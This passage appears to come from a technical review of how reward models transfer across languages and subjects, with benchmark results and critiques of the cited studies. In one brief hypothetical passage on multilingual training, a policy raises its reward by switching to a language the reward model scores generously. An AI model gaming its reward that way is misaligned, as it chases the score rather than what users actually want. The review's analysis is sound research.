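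This test is fairer than the translated RewardBench in one respect. Qwen wrote the responses directly in the target language, so translation errors in the test pairs can't explain the result. But the target-language reward models were still trained on translated text, and errors in that text could have affected them. The result is therefore decent evidence for using the English reward model as it is when a developer's only alternative is to translate an English dataset. It is less useful to a developer who could pay native annotators.

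The tie in Chinese may have occurred because weak chat judgments cancelled the English-trained 3B models' advantage in reasoning. Those models were much worse than the Chinese-trained ones at ranking Chinese chat, and AlpacaEval consists of general instructions.

### Existing reward models on translated and native text

Hong and colleagues also ran four existing evaluators on the translated RewardBench. ArmoRM-8B and OffsetBias-8B are English-trained reward models with reward heads, while GPT-4o and Self-Taught-Llama-70B write out their verdicts. All four scored 87–90% in English, 79–83% in Spanish and Italian, and 70–76% in Korean and Chinese.

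Hong and colleagues take these scores as more evidence of strong transfer. The scores are well above chance, but there is no model of similar size trained in the target language to compare them with. Very different systems lost accuracy in much the same pattern, which suggests that translation made the test harder or noisier for all of them.

For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 instructions in Korean, mostly about Korean culture and knowledge, and collected responses from 31 language models. Human annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. The researchers paired responses scoring above 3 with those scoring 2 or less, which gave 818 pairs.

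Four reward models trained only on English preferences ranked between 81.1% and 90.2% of these pairs correctly. OffsetBias-8B ranked 89.1% correctly, compared with 74.5% on the Korean translation of RewardBench. Part of that difference must come from these pairs, which were easy by design because the two responses were far apart in quality. Still, training on English preferences was enough for the models to tell good Korean answers from poor ones.

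Son and colleagues also tested 20 language models as prompted judges. After they adjusted for model size, a model's score on the English RewardBench predicted its accuracy on the Korean pairs, but its general ability in Korean did not. With only 20 models, this is suggestive at best, but skill at judging may be scarcer than knowledge of the language, which would help explain why an English reward model can compete at all.

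However, they did not train a Korean reward model, so their results don't show whether Korean preferences would have done better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) has the same limitation. Several existing reward models agreed with roughly 58 to 69% of human votes on Spanish and French prompts, but the paper did not compare them with a reward model trained on Spanish or French votes.

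### Comparisons with native preferences

Wu and colleagues used native summary ratings in every language, and their English reward model still produced better policies than the native reward models did. But the English model was trained on many more ratings, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' language.

HelpSteer3-Preference is a newer source of native labels. Fluent speakers compared 8,063 pairs of responses in 13 languages, including Chinese, Korean, Polish and Indonesian. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on these pairs and another on the collection's 32,413 English pairs, both with a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone.

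The tests were in English, so only the multilingual model had to transfer. It scored higher than the English model on RM-Bench, a benchmark of small errors in otherwise good answers (82.4% to 79.9%), but lower on JudgeBench, which tests the ability to spot correct answers (69.4% to 73.7%).

The RM-Bench result depends heavily on style. The multilingual model scored higher when the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted (80.0% to 71.1%), but the English model scored higher when the better response had those features (92.1% to 86.5%). The English model also worked better for training an English policy. It raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it to 69.8. Native preferences from other languages thus transferred into English with mixed success, but these results can't establish whether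 the English model would have beaten the multilingual one in Korean or Polish.

*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison, in Chinese. The researchers built a test from 2,492 Chinese prompts, about half from existing datasets and half from real users. Professional annotators compared and ranked five responses to each prompt. The researchers then trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on different preference datasets and measured how often each model agreed with the annotators. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

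| Training data | Language | Prompts from datasets | Prompts from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Huozi | Chinese | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| HH-RLHF | English | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Skywork | English | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraFeedback | English | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Cheems, labelled by GPT-4o | Chinese | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Cheems, labelled by people | Chinese | 85.2 | 82.3 |

The best English datasets beat all four older Chinese ones, of which Huozi was the strongest. This extends Hong and colleagues' finding to a much larger backbone and a test written in Chinese rather than translated. HH-RLHF-cn appears from its name to be a Chinese version of HH-RLHF. If so, the English original beat the Chinese version by 4.9 and 9.4 points on untranslated Chinese text.

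English data beat the older Chinese datasets partly because those datasets were poor. A reward model trained on one of them, from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, agreed with the annotators less than half the time. *COIG-P* (2025) found that training a policy on a small Zhihu preference set lowered its overall score on Chinese tasks from 4.96 to 4.75, and that another Chinese set, CVALUES, lowered it to 3.54.

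The English advantage disappears against better Chinese data. The human-labelled Cheems data, with 37,618 comparisons, beat every English dataset by at least 7 points on both halves of the test. The version labelled by GPT-4o had 332,370 comparisons but did no better than UltraFeedback, an English dataset labelled by GPT-4. The gain therefore came with the human labels, not with Chinese prompts and responses alone.

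Wen and colleagues collected those human labels under the same annotation protocol as the test, which gave the labels an advantage besides being native. Annotators settled disagreements by written guidelines rather than personal taste, so a reward model trained on their labels learns the guidelines along with whatever Chinese speakers prefer. Measuring how much of the 7 points comes from the language would require labelling English responses under the same guidelines and training a reward model on them. The human-labelled Chinese model also scored 89.7% on the original English RewardBench, so much of what it had learned wasn't specific to Chinese.

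Developers now have enough native data to run a cleaner comparison in a few languages. A public set of about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which *mR3* (2025) used for training, spans 126 languages, and 10% of it is Polish. Even more data exists for French. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), which lets people vote between two anonymous chatbots, had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counted 137,293 French comparisons with a clear winner in its July 2026 release. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a French reward model on part of these votes and an English one on the same number of English arena votes, then tests both on the remaining French votes.

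## In which languages and on which questions does transfer break down?

English-trained reward models tend to rank responses least accurately in languages that their backbones handle poorly, and they lose more accuracy on chat and safety than on mathematics and code. Even where the ranking is accurate, scores in different languages are often not comparable. Most labels in the large multilingual benchmarks are copied from English, so these benchmarks can't be used to measure how well reward models work when speakers of different languages want different answers.

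### Accuracy in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test, *M-RewardBench*. They translated about 2,870 of RewardBench's English pairs into 23 languages with Google Translate, and removed pairs with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English. They tested 25 evaluators of three kinds: reward models with a reward head, implicit reward models trained with DPO, and chat models prompted to pick the better response.

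Every evaluator did worse on the translations than on the English originals. The prompted judges lost 3 points on average, and the other two kinds lost more than 8. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for five of the strongest evaluators.

| Evaluator | Kind | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
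| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted judge | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward head | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Reward head | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Implicit reward | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Most of the prompted judges were much larger than the reward models, which may explain part of their advantage. Size can't explain all of it, because Gemma 2 9B is about the same size as the two models with reward heads and lost far less in chat.

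Performance fell least on reasoning, perhaps because much of that category is program code, which should change little in translation. For the evaluators that return a number, performance fell most on chat. Hong and colleagues' English-trained 3B models were also weak at Chinese chat.

Averaged over all evaluators, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Languages with more training data did better, as did those in Latin or Cyrillic script. Individual models varied much more, as these accuracies (%) show:

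| Evaluator | Spanish | Greek | Hebrew | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.7 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 75.4 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 72.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 57.5 |

URM's worst language by far was Hebrew, in which BTRM matched its own average. BTRM's worst were Greek and Hindi, where URM fell only about 3 points below its average. Both models ranked the same translated pairs, so bad translations or something inherently hard about Hebrew can't be the whole cause. The two have different backbones, Llama and Qwen, and probably differ in how well those backbones handle each language. (They also learned from different preference data, so the comparison isn't clean.)

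Translation accounts for some of the loss. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points. For prompted judges, that is as large as the average drop from English to other languages.

### Newer reward models

All of those evaluators date from 2024 or earlier. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a multilingual backbone and English-only preference training. It ranked 88.2% of M-RewardBench's pairs correctly, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best evaluator in 2024, and 76.2% for URM.

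The improvement did not close the gap between languages. The Skywork model averaged 90.7% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3% in the remaining languages. That 3.4-point gap is about the same as URM's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a prompted judge from 2026, averaged 90.8% overall, with a gap of less than a point. The paper gives no English accuracy for either model, so the drop from English is unknown.

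The Skywork model was also useful in some small languages. Zhang and colleagues had EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, write 64 responses to each prompt. They used the Skywork scores to form preference pairs, then trained EuroLLM-9B on them with DPO. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the trained models beat the original in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. No people judged the results. All of the languages use the Latin script, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work in a language with a different script, such as Amharic.

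### Tests beyond translated English

M-RewardBench includes no language with very scarce data. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) covers 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, and was built without translating whole preference datasets. Its 4,981 pairs include chat replies that people had ranked, correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and questions about rhymes and alphabetical order. Other pairs test whether an evaluator penalizes stray foreign words or prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

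The 12 evaluators scored between 51.0% and 76.2% overall. On average, their accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the language questions and 18.4% lower on the safety questions.

In mathematics, however, accuracy was higher in lower-resource languages. Son and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote the solutions, made less convincing mistakes in languages it handled poorly. In practice, a reward model may likewise rank responses well in a low-resource language while the policy is weak, then do worse once the policy's mistakes become harder to spot.

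Son and colleagues also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to olympiad mathematics questions in several languages. Rankings on MM-Eval predicted which reward models chose best (R² = 0.85), but rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench did not. This is weak evidence because it covers only five models and one task, but it is a reason not to treat a score of 88.2% on M-RewardBench as a measure of how useful a reward model will be.

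### Judging answers about images

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, April 2026) extended the question to judges that see an image along with the two responses. It used Gemini-3-Pro to translate VL-RewardBench, an English set of response pairs with images, into 24 languages, and tested 22 vision-language models in each language and in English. Almost all were general models prompted to choose the better response, so the results concern judging across languages more than the transfer of English preference training.

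GPT-5 was almost equally accurate everywhere, with 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the lowest-resource language in the set. Most other models did worst in Kazakh, and the open ones often fell a long way:

| Judge | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65.3 | 58.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 40.1 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, averaged 49.5%. It did no better in English, so its problem was the task rather than the language.

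On a second set, about charts, Kazakh was again the worst language for 10 of 15 open models. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with GPT-5. In a check of 300 examples, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time.

Laskar and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two weaker translators. Average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. The models stayed in the same order, which they take as evidence that the differences between languages are real, but a stable ranking of models is weak evidence of that. If translation quality alone can change accuracy by 10 points, and Gemini-3-Pro translates into Kazakh less well than into Spanish, some of the Kazakh drop may come from the translation. GPT-5's steady score suggests that a strong enough judge can still understand the Kazakh pairs.

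### Correct rankings, incomparable scores

Ranking accuracy can also hide a problem. Suppose that a reward model's score depends on quality in this way:

score = b + a · quality

where a and b vary by language. The constant b is the offset from the earlier worked example, which cancels within a language, and the multiplier a sets the size of the gap between two responses. Neither affects ranking accuracy as long as a is positive, but a difference in either makes scores incomparable between languages.

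MM-Eval measures a with a separate test in 122 languages. An evaluator scores a reading-comprehension exercise and a scrambled version of it, in which the passage, question and answers come from different exercises. The content is identical in every language. The Language Consistency Index is the average over languages of

(mean score of good versions − mean score of scrambled versions) / (the largest such difference in any language)

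An index of 1 means that the gap between scores for good and scrambled exercises is the same in every language. Proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or more, but open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6, so their average gap was only about 60% of the gap in their best language. The fewer resources a language had, the lower the scores for good exercises and the higher the scores for scrambled ones. Prometheus2-8x7B, an open judge, gave one good exercise 5 points in English and 1 in Malayalam, citing a nonexistent flaw.

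### Do lower-resource languages get higher scores?

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) reported that evaluators give higher scores to responses in languages with less data. The study used parallel prompts and responses in English and 22 other languages from RewardBench and M-RewardBench. Four prompted judges rated each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models, including URM and BTRM, gave their usual scores.

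The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models scored Greek highest on average and English lowest. Languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, tended to have higher average reward scores (rank correlation −0.81). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

These shifts matter when a developer applies one cutoff to every language. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at each reward model's median score, so that half of all responses passed. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 33.4 percentage points. For one Skywork reward model on safety questions, 23% of English responses passed and 67% of Ukrainian ones. The model still ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. One prompt asked why free speech leads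 to hate speech. A response that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

However, Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected response from each pair. MM-Eval, which tested one of the same Skywork models, found that in low-resource languages bad responses score higher but good ones score lower. The evidence fits scores being compressed towards the middle at least as well as it fits a general rise. Zhou and colleagues' figures show some compression. After they removed each language's average, the standard deviation of reward scores was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. Scoring the preferred responses as well would show whether they also rise.

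Two claims in the study also need correcting. Gureja and colleagues translated M-RewardBench with Google Translate, not with professional human translators as the study states. Ranking accuracy also varies across languages, although the study describes it as uniformly high. URM's accuracy on chat fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, close to the 50% expected by chance.

#### Is uncertainty the cause?

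Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators inflate scores when they are unsure what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty by summing the negative log-probabilities that the reward model's backbone assigned to a response's tokens, so less probable responses counted as more uncertain. Languages with higher totals tended to receive higher reward scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

This measure depends heavily on how many tokens a text is split into. The Llama backbone's average total was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the average per token was nearly the same (34.0 and 33.5). A reward model that favoured longer token sequences could produce the same correlation. The per-token values are also high enough that there may be an error in the calculation, since guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give about 12.

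Measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities give better evidence that reward models score responses higher in languages where they are less certain. URM predicts five separate attributes of a response, and it gave higher scores in languages where those predictions differed more (a correlation of 0.73). Two prompted judges gave higher scores in languages where their repeated judgments varied more (0.65 and 0.68). But within a single language, less probable responses often scored lower, especially in chat. Uncertainty may therefore explain part of the difference between languages, though unfamiliar text doesn't generally score higher.

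#### Correcting the scores

Subtracting each language's average score, which amounts to using a separate cutoff for each language, reduced the average gap in pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. By definition, it also removed all the variation in average scores. The remaining gap comes from differences between languages in the spread of scores, and from responses that score higher or lower in particular languages in ways that one constant per language can't correct.

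Using a separate cutoff for each language also requires software that identifies the language. Zhou and colleagues put English wrappers around Hindi content, and a common language detector labelled 44% of the resulting texts as English. When they applied the more lenient English cutoff to this mixed text, 75% passed instead of the intended 50%.

### Training on several languages at once

Reinforcement learning usually compares each score with a baseline, then makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. The choice of baseline determines whether a language offset does any harm. Suppose that a batch contains two English and two Hindi responses, and that Hindi scores are 3 points too high:

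| Response | Score | Relative to batch average | Relative to average for its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, worse | 1 | −2.5 | −1 |
| English, better | 3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Hindi, worse | 4 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Hindi, better | 6 | +2.5 | +1 |

If the baseline is the batch average, training discourages the better English response and encourages the worse Hindi one. Using a separate average for each prompt removes the offset. PPO normally uses a learned prediction of the score as its baseline, which can also correct for the offset because the prediction can depend on the prompt's language.

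A baseline for each prompt doesn't help if the policy can choose which language to answer in. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy could then raise its reward by switching to a generously scored language, but they did no training to test this. The baseline also doesn't correct a smaller multiplier a, which weakens the training signal. Dividing by the spread of scores for each prompt would correct this, but could amplify noise where the reward model barely distinguishes between the responses.

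The offset may be small among closely related languages. Zhang and colleagues scored EuroLLM's responses in seven western European languages, and the average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. When they built preference pairs from all seven languages, each language supplied chosen and rejected responses at similar rates. But the responses were not translations of one another, so a positive offset in Danish, for example, could have raised the scores of weaker Danish answers to match the rest.

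### When speakers want different answers

So far, a failure has meant that the reward model disagreed with a label assumed to be right in every language. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but less clearly so for the question about free speech and hate speech, where the English label favours the response that challenges the premise. M-RewardBench gives the pair the same label in every language, although people in countries with different speech laws might not agree with it.

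Such a benchmark is misleading about these differences. If Korean speakers would reverse the English label on 10% of pairs, a reward model that reproduced Korean preferences perfectly would score only 90% on the Korean translation. The benchmark would rank it below a model that reproduced English preferences perfectly and scored 100%, even though the first model would be better for Korean users.

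Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample of the translated pairs. At first, the speakers agreed with the English labels on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the researchers filtered and revised the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Most disagreements concerned safety, where speakers had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels to match what the category was meant to test.

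That is a sensible way to build a test of refusals, but communities could also differ on how much risk justifies a refusal, and a procedure that treats disagreement as error will remove real differences along with mistakes. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences were reversed between English and another language, and that their benchmark doesn't test for cultural preferences.

Tests with native labels don't isolate such differences either. The Korean pairs described earlier set good answers against poor ones, so they can test whether a reward model marks down a wrong answer about a Korean holiday, but not whether it picks the one Koreans would prefer from two acceptable answers. In the Chinese Cheems experiment, native labels could have had an advantage either because they captured Chinese preferences or because the training and test labels followed the same guidelines.

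These results therefore don't establish whether an English-trained reward model imposes one community's preferences on another. A direct test would have speakers of two languages label the same pairs, then evaluate the model only on pairs where the two groups clearly disagree. Overall accuracy could be high even if the model's preferences matched the English speakers' labels on all of these pairs.

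## Do reward models transfer between subjects and tasks?

Reward models can transfer between subjects, but less reliably than between widely used languages. Models trained on mathematics choose between programs about as well as models trained on programs, but they are almost no help in choosing between answers to law questions. Nearly all of the evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, so we can infer little from it about subjects where people want something other than correctness.

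### From Reddit posts to news articles

In an early test at OpenAI, researchers trained reward models on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then had the models rank summaries of news articles (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). On the news pairs, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with human labelers 62.4% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed 66.5% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

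That result is good, but a better one is possible. Suppose each pair has a consensus answer that every labeler independently gives 79% of the time. Two labelers then agree on about 67% of pairs (0.79² + 0.21²), while a reward model that always gave the consensus answer would agree with a labeler on 79%. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a reward model on news comparisons, so their results don't show how much of that gap such training would have closed.

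The reward models predicted the labelers' choices on news better than length did, so they measured more than length. But they still favored longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The policy also transferred. After reinforcement learning on Reddit posts alone, it wrote news summaries that labelers rated almost as highly as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward model influenced these summaries indirectly, since it never scored a news summary during training.

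Summarizing news is similar to summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers rated both kinds of summary for coverage, accuracy and coherence, so the two tasks differed much more in their texts than in what made a summary good.

### From mathematics to code

More recent tests often use process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. These models usually learn from steps marked correct or incorrect, using the pointwise loss.

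In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two process reward models from Qwen2.5-72B, one on solutions to mathematics problems and the other on solutions to programming problems. For each test problem, each reward model picked one of eight programs written by each of two Qwen coding models, and one of four written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four coding benchmarks.

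| Policy | One sample | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics-trained model did better than the code-trained one in 8 of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, worse in 2 and equally well in 2. Chen and colleagues report that it brought an average improvement of 4%, but they don't state the baseline. In their detailed results, the average improvement is 4.7 points over a single sample and 2.7 over a majority vote. Its lead over the code-trained model averages only 0.9 points, and some of the individual leads amount to very few problems. On HumanEval+, for example, the difference between 91.5% and 89.0% is four of the 164 problems.

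The code-trained model may also have been a weak point of comparison. A language model produced its step labels, whereas some of the mathematics labels came from people. Chen and colleagues also kept only the mathematics labels for which several language models agreed on where the error was. The mathematics-trained model may have done well partly because its training data was cleaner, as with English data and its translations.

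To see what the reward model was selecting for, Chen and colleagues compared the chosen responses inside a reference language model F. For each response s they calculated how much every weight θ_i contributed to the output,

A_i(s) = |θ_i · ∂F(s)/∂θ_i|

and measured how closely the resulting lists of numbers matched. Unselected mathematics and code responses had a similarity of 26.75. Selecting on one side raised this to about 29, and selecting on both sides raised it to 30.95.

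They conclude that the reward model prefers similar patterns of reasoning in both subjects, such as reconsidering an earlier step. However, correct solutions may resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, in which case any good selector would raise the similarity. Repeating the measurement on programs selected by running tests would help separate the two explanations.

### Is mathematics a better source than code?

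Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, tested transfer from mathematics to code and from code to mathematics. They trained one selector on each subject, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Each selector is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and without a reward head. It reads all the candidate solutions together and writes the number of the best one.

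The table shows how many points each model gained over the same model without this training. The mathematics column averages three competition benchmarks, and the code column uses LiveCodeBench. Results in both columns are averaged over candidates from three policies.

| Training | Gain in mathematics | Gain in code |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +10.3 | +1.3 |
| Code | +3.4 | +1.2 |

Toshniwal and colleagues describe the transfer as asymmetric, with mathematics helping code more than the reverse. This is true when each gain is compared with the gain from training on the target subject itself. Mathematics training worked as well on code as code training did, while code training gave only a third of the gain in mathematics that mathematics training gave. In absolute points, however, code training helped mathematics more than mathematics training helped code. The code selector's main weakness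 was that training improved it little even on code.

Unreliable labels for code may be the reason. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. Software can check a final mathematical answer more reliably. Toshniwal and colleagues also suggest that programs are harder to compare, because choosing between them means checking unusual inputs and running time as well as the main idea. Either way, the results don't show that judging mathematics is a more general skill than judging code.

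### Mathematical reward models in law and biology

Mathematics and programming are unusually similar, so subjects that involve little calculation are a better test of how widely the same training helps. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical process reward models on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. The study used about 150 questions from each category, with 16 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

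The reward models' scores set the weights in a vote among solutions. Each solution voted for its final answer with a weight equal to its lowest step score. If nine solutions answer B with a weight of 0.5 each and seven answer C with a weight of 0.7 each, C wins by 4.9 to 4.5. If the scores carry no information, the weights tend to even out and the result is close to an ordinary majority vote. The gain over a majority vote therefore indicates what the reward model adds.

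The table shows these gains for two mathematical models and for VersaPRM, a model that Zeng and colleagues trained on all the categories.

| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
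| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

In physics the math reward models gained about as much as in mathematics or somewhat less, but in the last four subjects they gained at most a point, or roughly one question. (The paper's abstract reports a 1.3-point gain in law for the Qwen model, but in the detailed results that figure is for another model, Math-Shepherd.) History was hard for VersaPRM too, so the low gains there may have little to do with transfer.

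With best-of-n, the reward models trained on mathematics did no better than a majority vote outside mathematics. But in Chen and colleagues' code experiment, the mathematics-trained model's choices beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 cases. The difference in subject may not fully explain this, since the model in the code experiment had 72 billion parameters and the others had 7 or 8 billion. A large mathematical reward model might do better in law.

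### Missing knowledge, or the wrong kind of checking?

A wrong step in mathematics often shows up in the text as a line that doesn't follow from the one before, but an answer about contract law can be consistent and still state the wrong rule. To catch that error, a reward model needs both a backbone that has learned the rule and training that made its scores depend on whether such claims are true.

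Comparing LlamaPRM800K with VersaPRM suggests that the training was the larger problem. Zeng and colleagues made VersaPRM by training LlamaPRM800K further on 84,098 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, so the two have the same backbone. The new data included at most 500 questions per subject, none of them in the test, so it probably didn't teach the model much law. Yet the gain in law rose from 1.0 points with LlamaPRM800K to 7.9 with VersaPRM. The backbone probably already had useful legal knowledge, but the mathematical training had not taught the model to use it in scoring.

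Some of that improvement could have come from practice with the question format or with the Llama model's way of writing solutions. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the mathematics questions in their data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The version trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so format doesn't fully explain the improvement.

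The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was given the correct answer and marked the first wrong step in each solution. A manual check suggested that only about 75% of the solutions had the right label. When the researchers removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the model's instructions, its agreement with their judgment on solutions in which it had originally found no errors fell from 83% to 7%. Labelling steps in unfamiliar subjects is evidently hard even for a much larger model.

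Knowledge in the backbone still matters. A version of VersaPRM built on Qwen2.5-Math, which specializes in mathematics, did worse than the Llama version after training on the same multi-subject data. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its weaker general knowledge. The table fits that explanation, since the Qwen model gained more than LlamaPRM800K in mathematics and less in biology, law, philosophy and history. But the two backbones also differ in other ways, and most of these differences in gains are under a point.

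Mathematical step labels also seem to have added little outside mathematics once labels from other subjects were available. When Zeng and colleagues started training from the ordinary Llama chat model instead of LlamaPRM800K, the resulting reward model did worse in mathematics but about as well in other subjects.

### From formal logic to mathematics

If a reward model mainly needs to learn whether one step follows from another, pure logic should be good training for mathematics. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested a version of this idea with automatically generated proofs.

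The researchers started from a correct chain of logical deductions, changed one step so that it no longer followed, and recalculated the later steps as if the changed step were true. Software checked that the altered step was an error. Each chain was then translated into ordinary sentences that told a short story, such as one about a baker who makes animal-shaped pastries. The method gives the exact location of the first error, which is expensive to get from human annotators.

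Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on these chains and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. The average F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000.

Even this modest rise may overstate the transfer. F1 on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on solutions without. A model that accepts 90% of correct solutions but finds the error in only 2% of faulty ones scores 3.9. The untrained Llama model could therefore have scored 4.1 by giving nearly the same verdict every time, and part of the gain could come from learning to use both verdicts. Chi and Wang call the signal weak.

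The errors also differ in kind. Just over half of the training examples mix up "and", "or" and "exclusive or", and a typical wrong solution to an algebra problem probably contains none of these mistakes. In both subjects, steps should follow from earlier ones, but a reward model can learn to spot particular violations without learning the general rule.

Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to logic, looks stronger. In best-of-8 selection on seven reasoning benchmarks, mostly logical, two mathematics-adapted Qwen models averaged 61.0% and 60.1%, close to the 61.5% of Chi and Wang's Qwen-based model. The corresponding Llama results contain an error. On one benchmark, the reported accuracy of majority voting is 72.0%, but only 60.4% of the questions had a correct answer among the eight candidates.

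### Did CodeScaler learn to judge chat from code?

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most surprising claim of transfer, that learning to judge code improves a model's judgment in general. They trained a reward model on 52,574 pairs of programs, in which the preferred program passed every test and the other failed at least one. They also added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected program solved a different problem. The resulting model did better than the general-purpose SkyworkRM-8B on the chat and mathematics sections of RM-Bench as well as on code.

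The result is less surprising given that, according to an appendix, CodeScaler-8B started from the weights of SkyworkRM-8B, which already had extensive preference training. It therefore had most of its ability to judge chat before it saw any of the new code pairs, and only the change after code training can count as transfer. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the code training at three model sizes.

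| Size | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| 4B | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
| 8B | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

Chat and mathematics scores rose at every size, so the gains are probably real. Oddly, mathematics improved more than code each time. AceCodeRM-7B, an earlier reward model for code, scored only 66.7% on chat and 65.3% on mathematics. If it started from an ordinary language model, as reward models usually do, its scores show roughly what training on code preferences achieves without SkyworkRM's earlier training.

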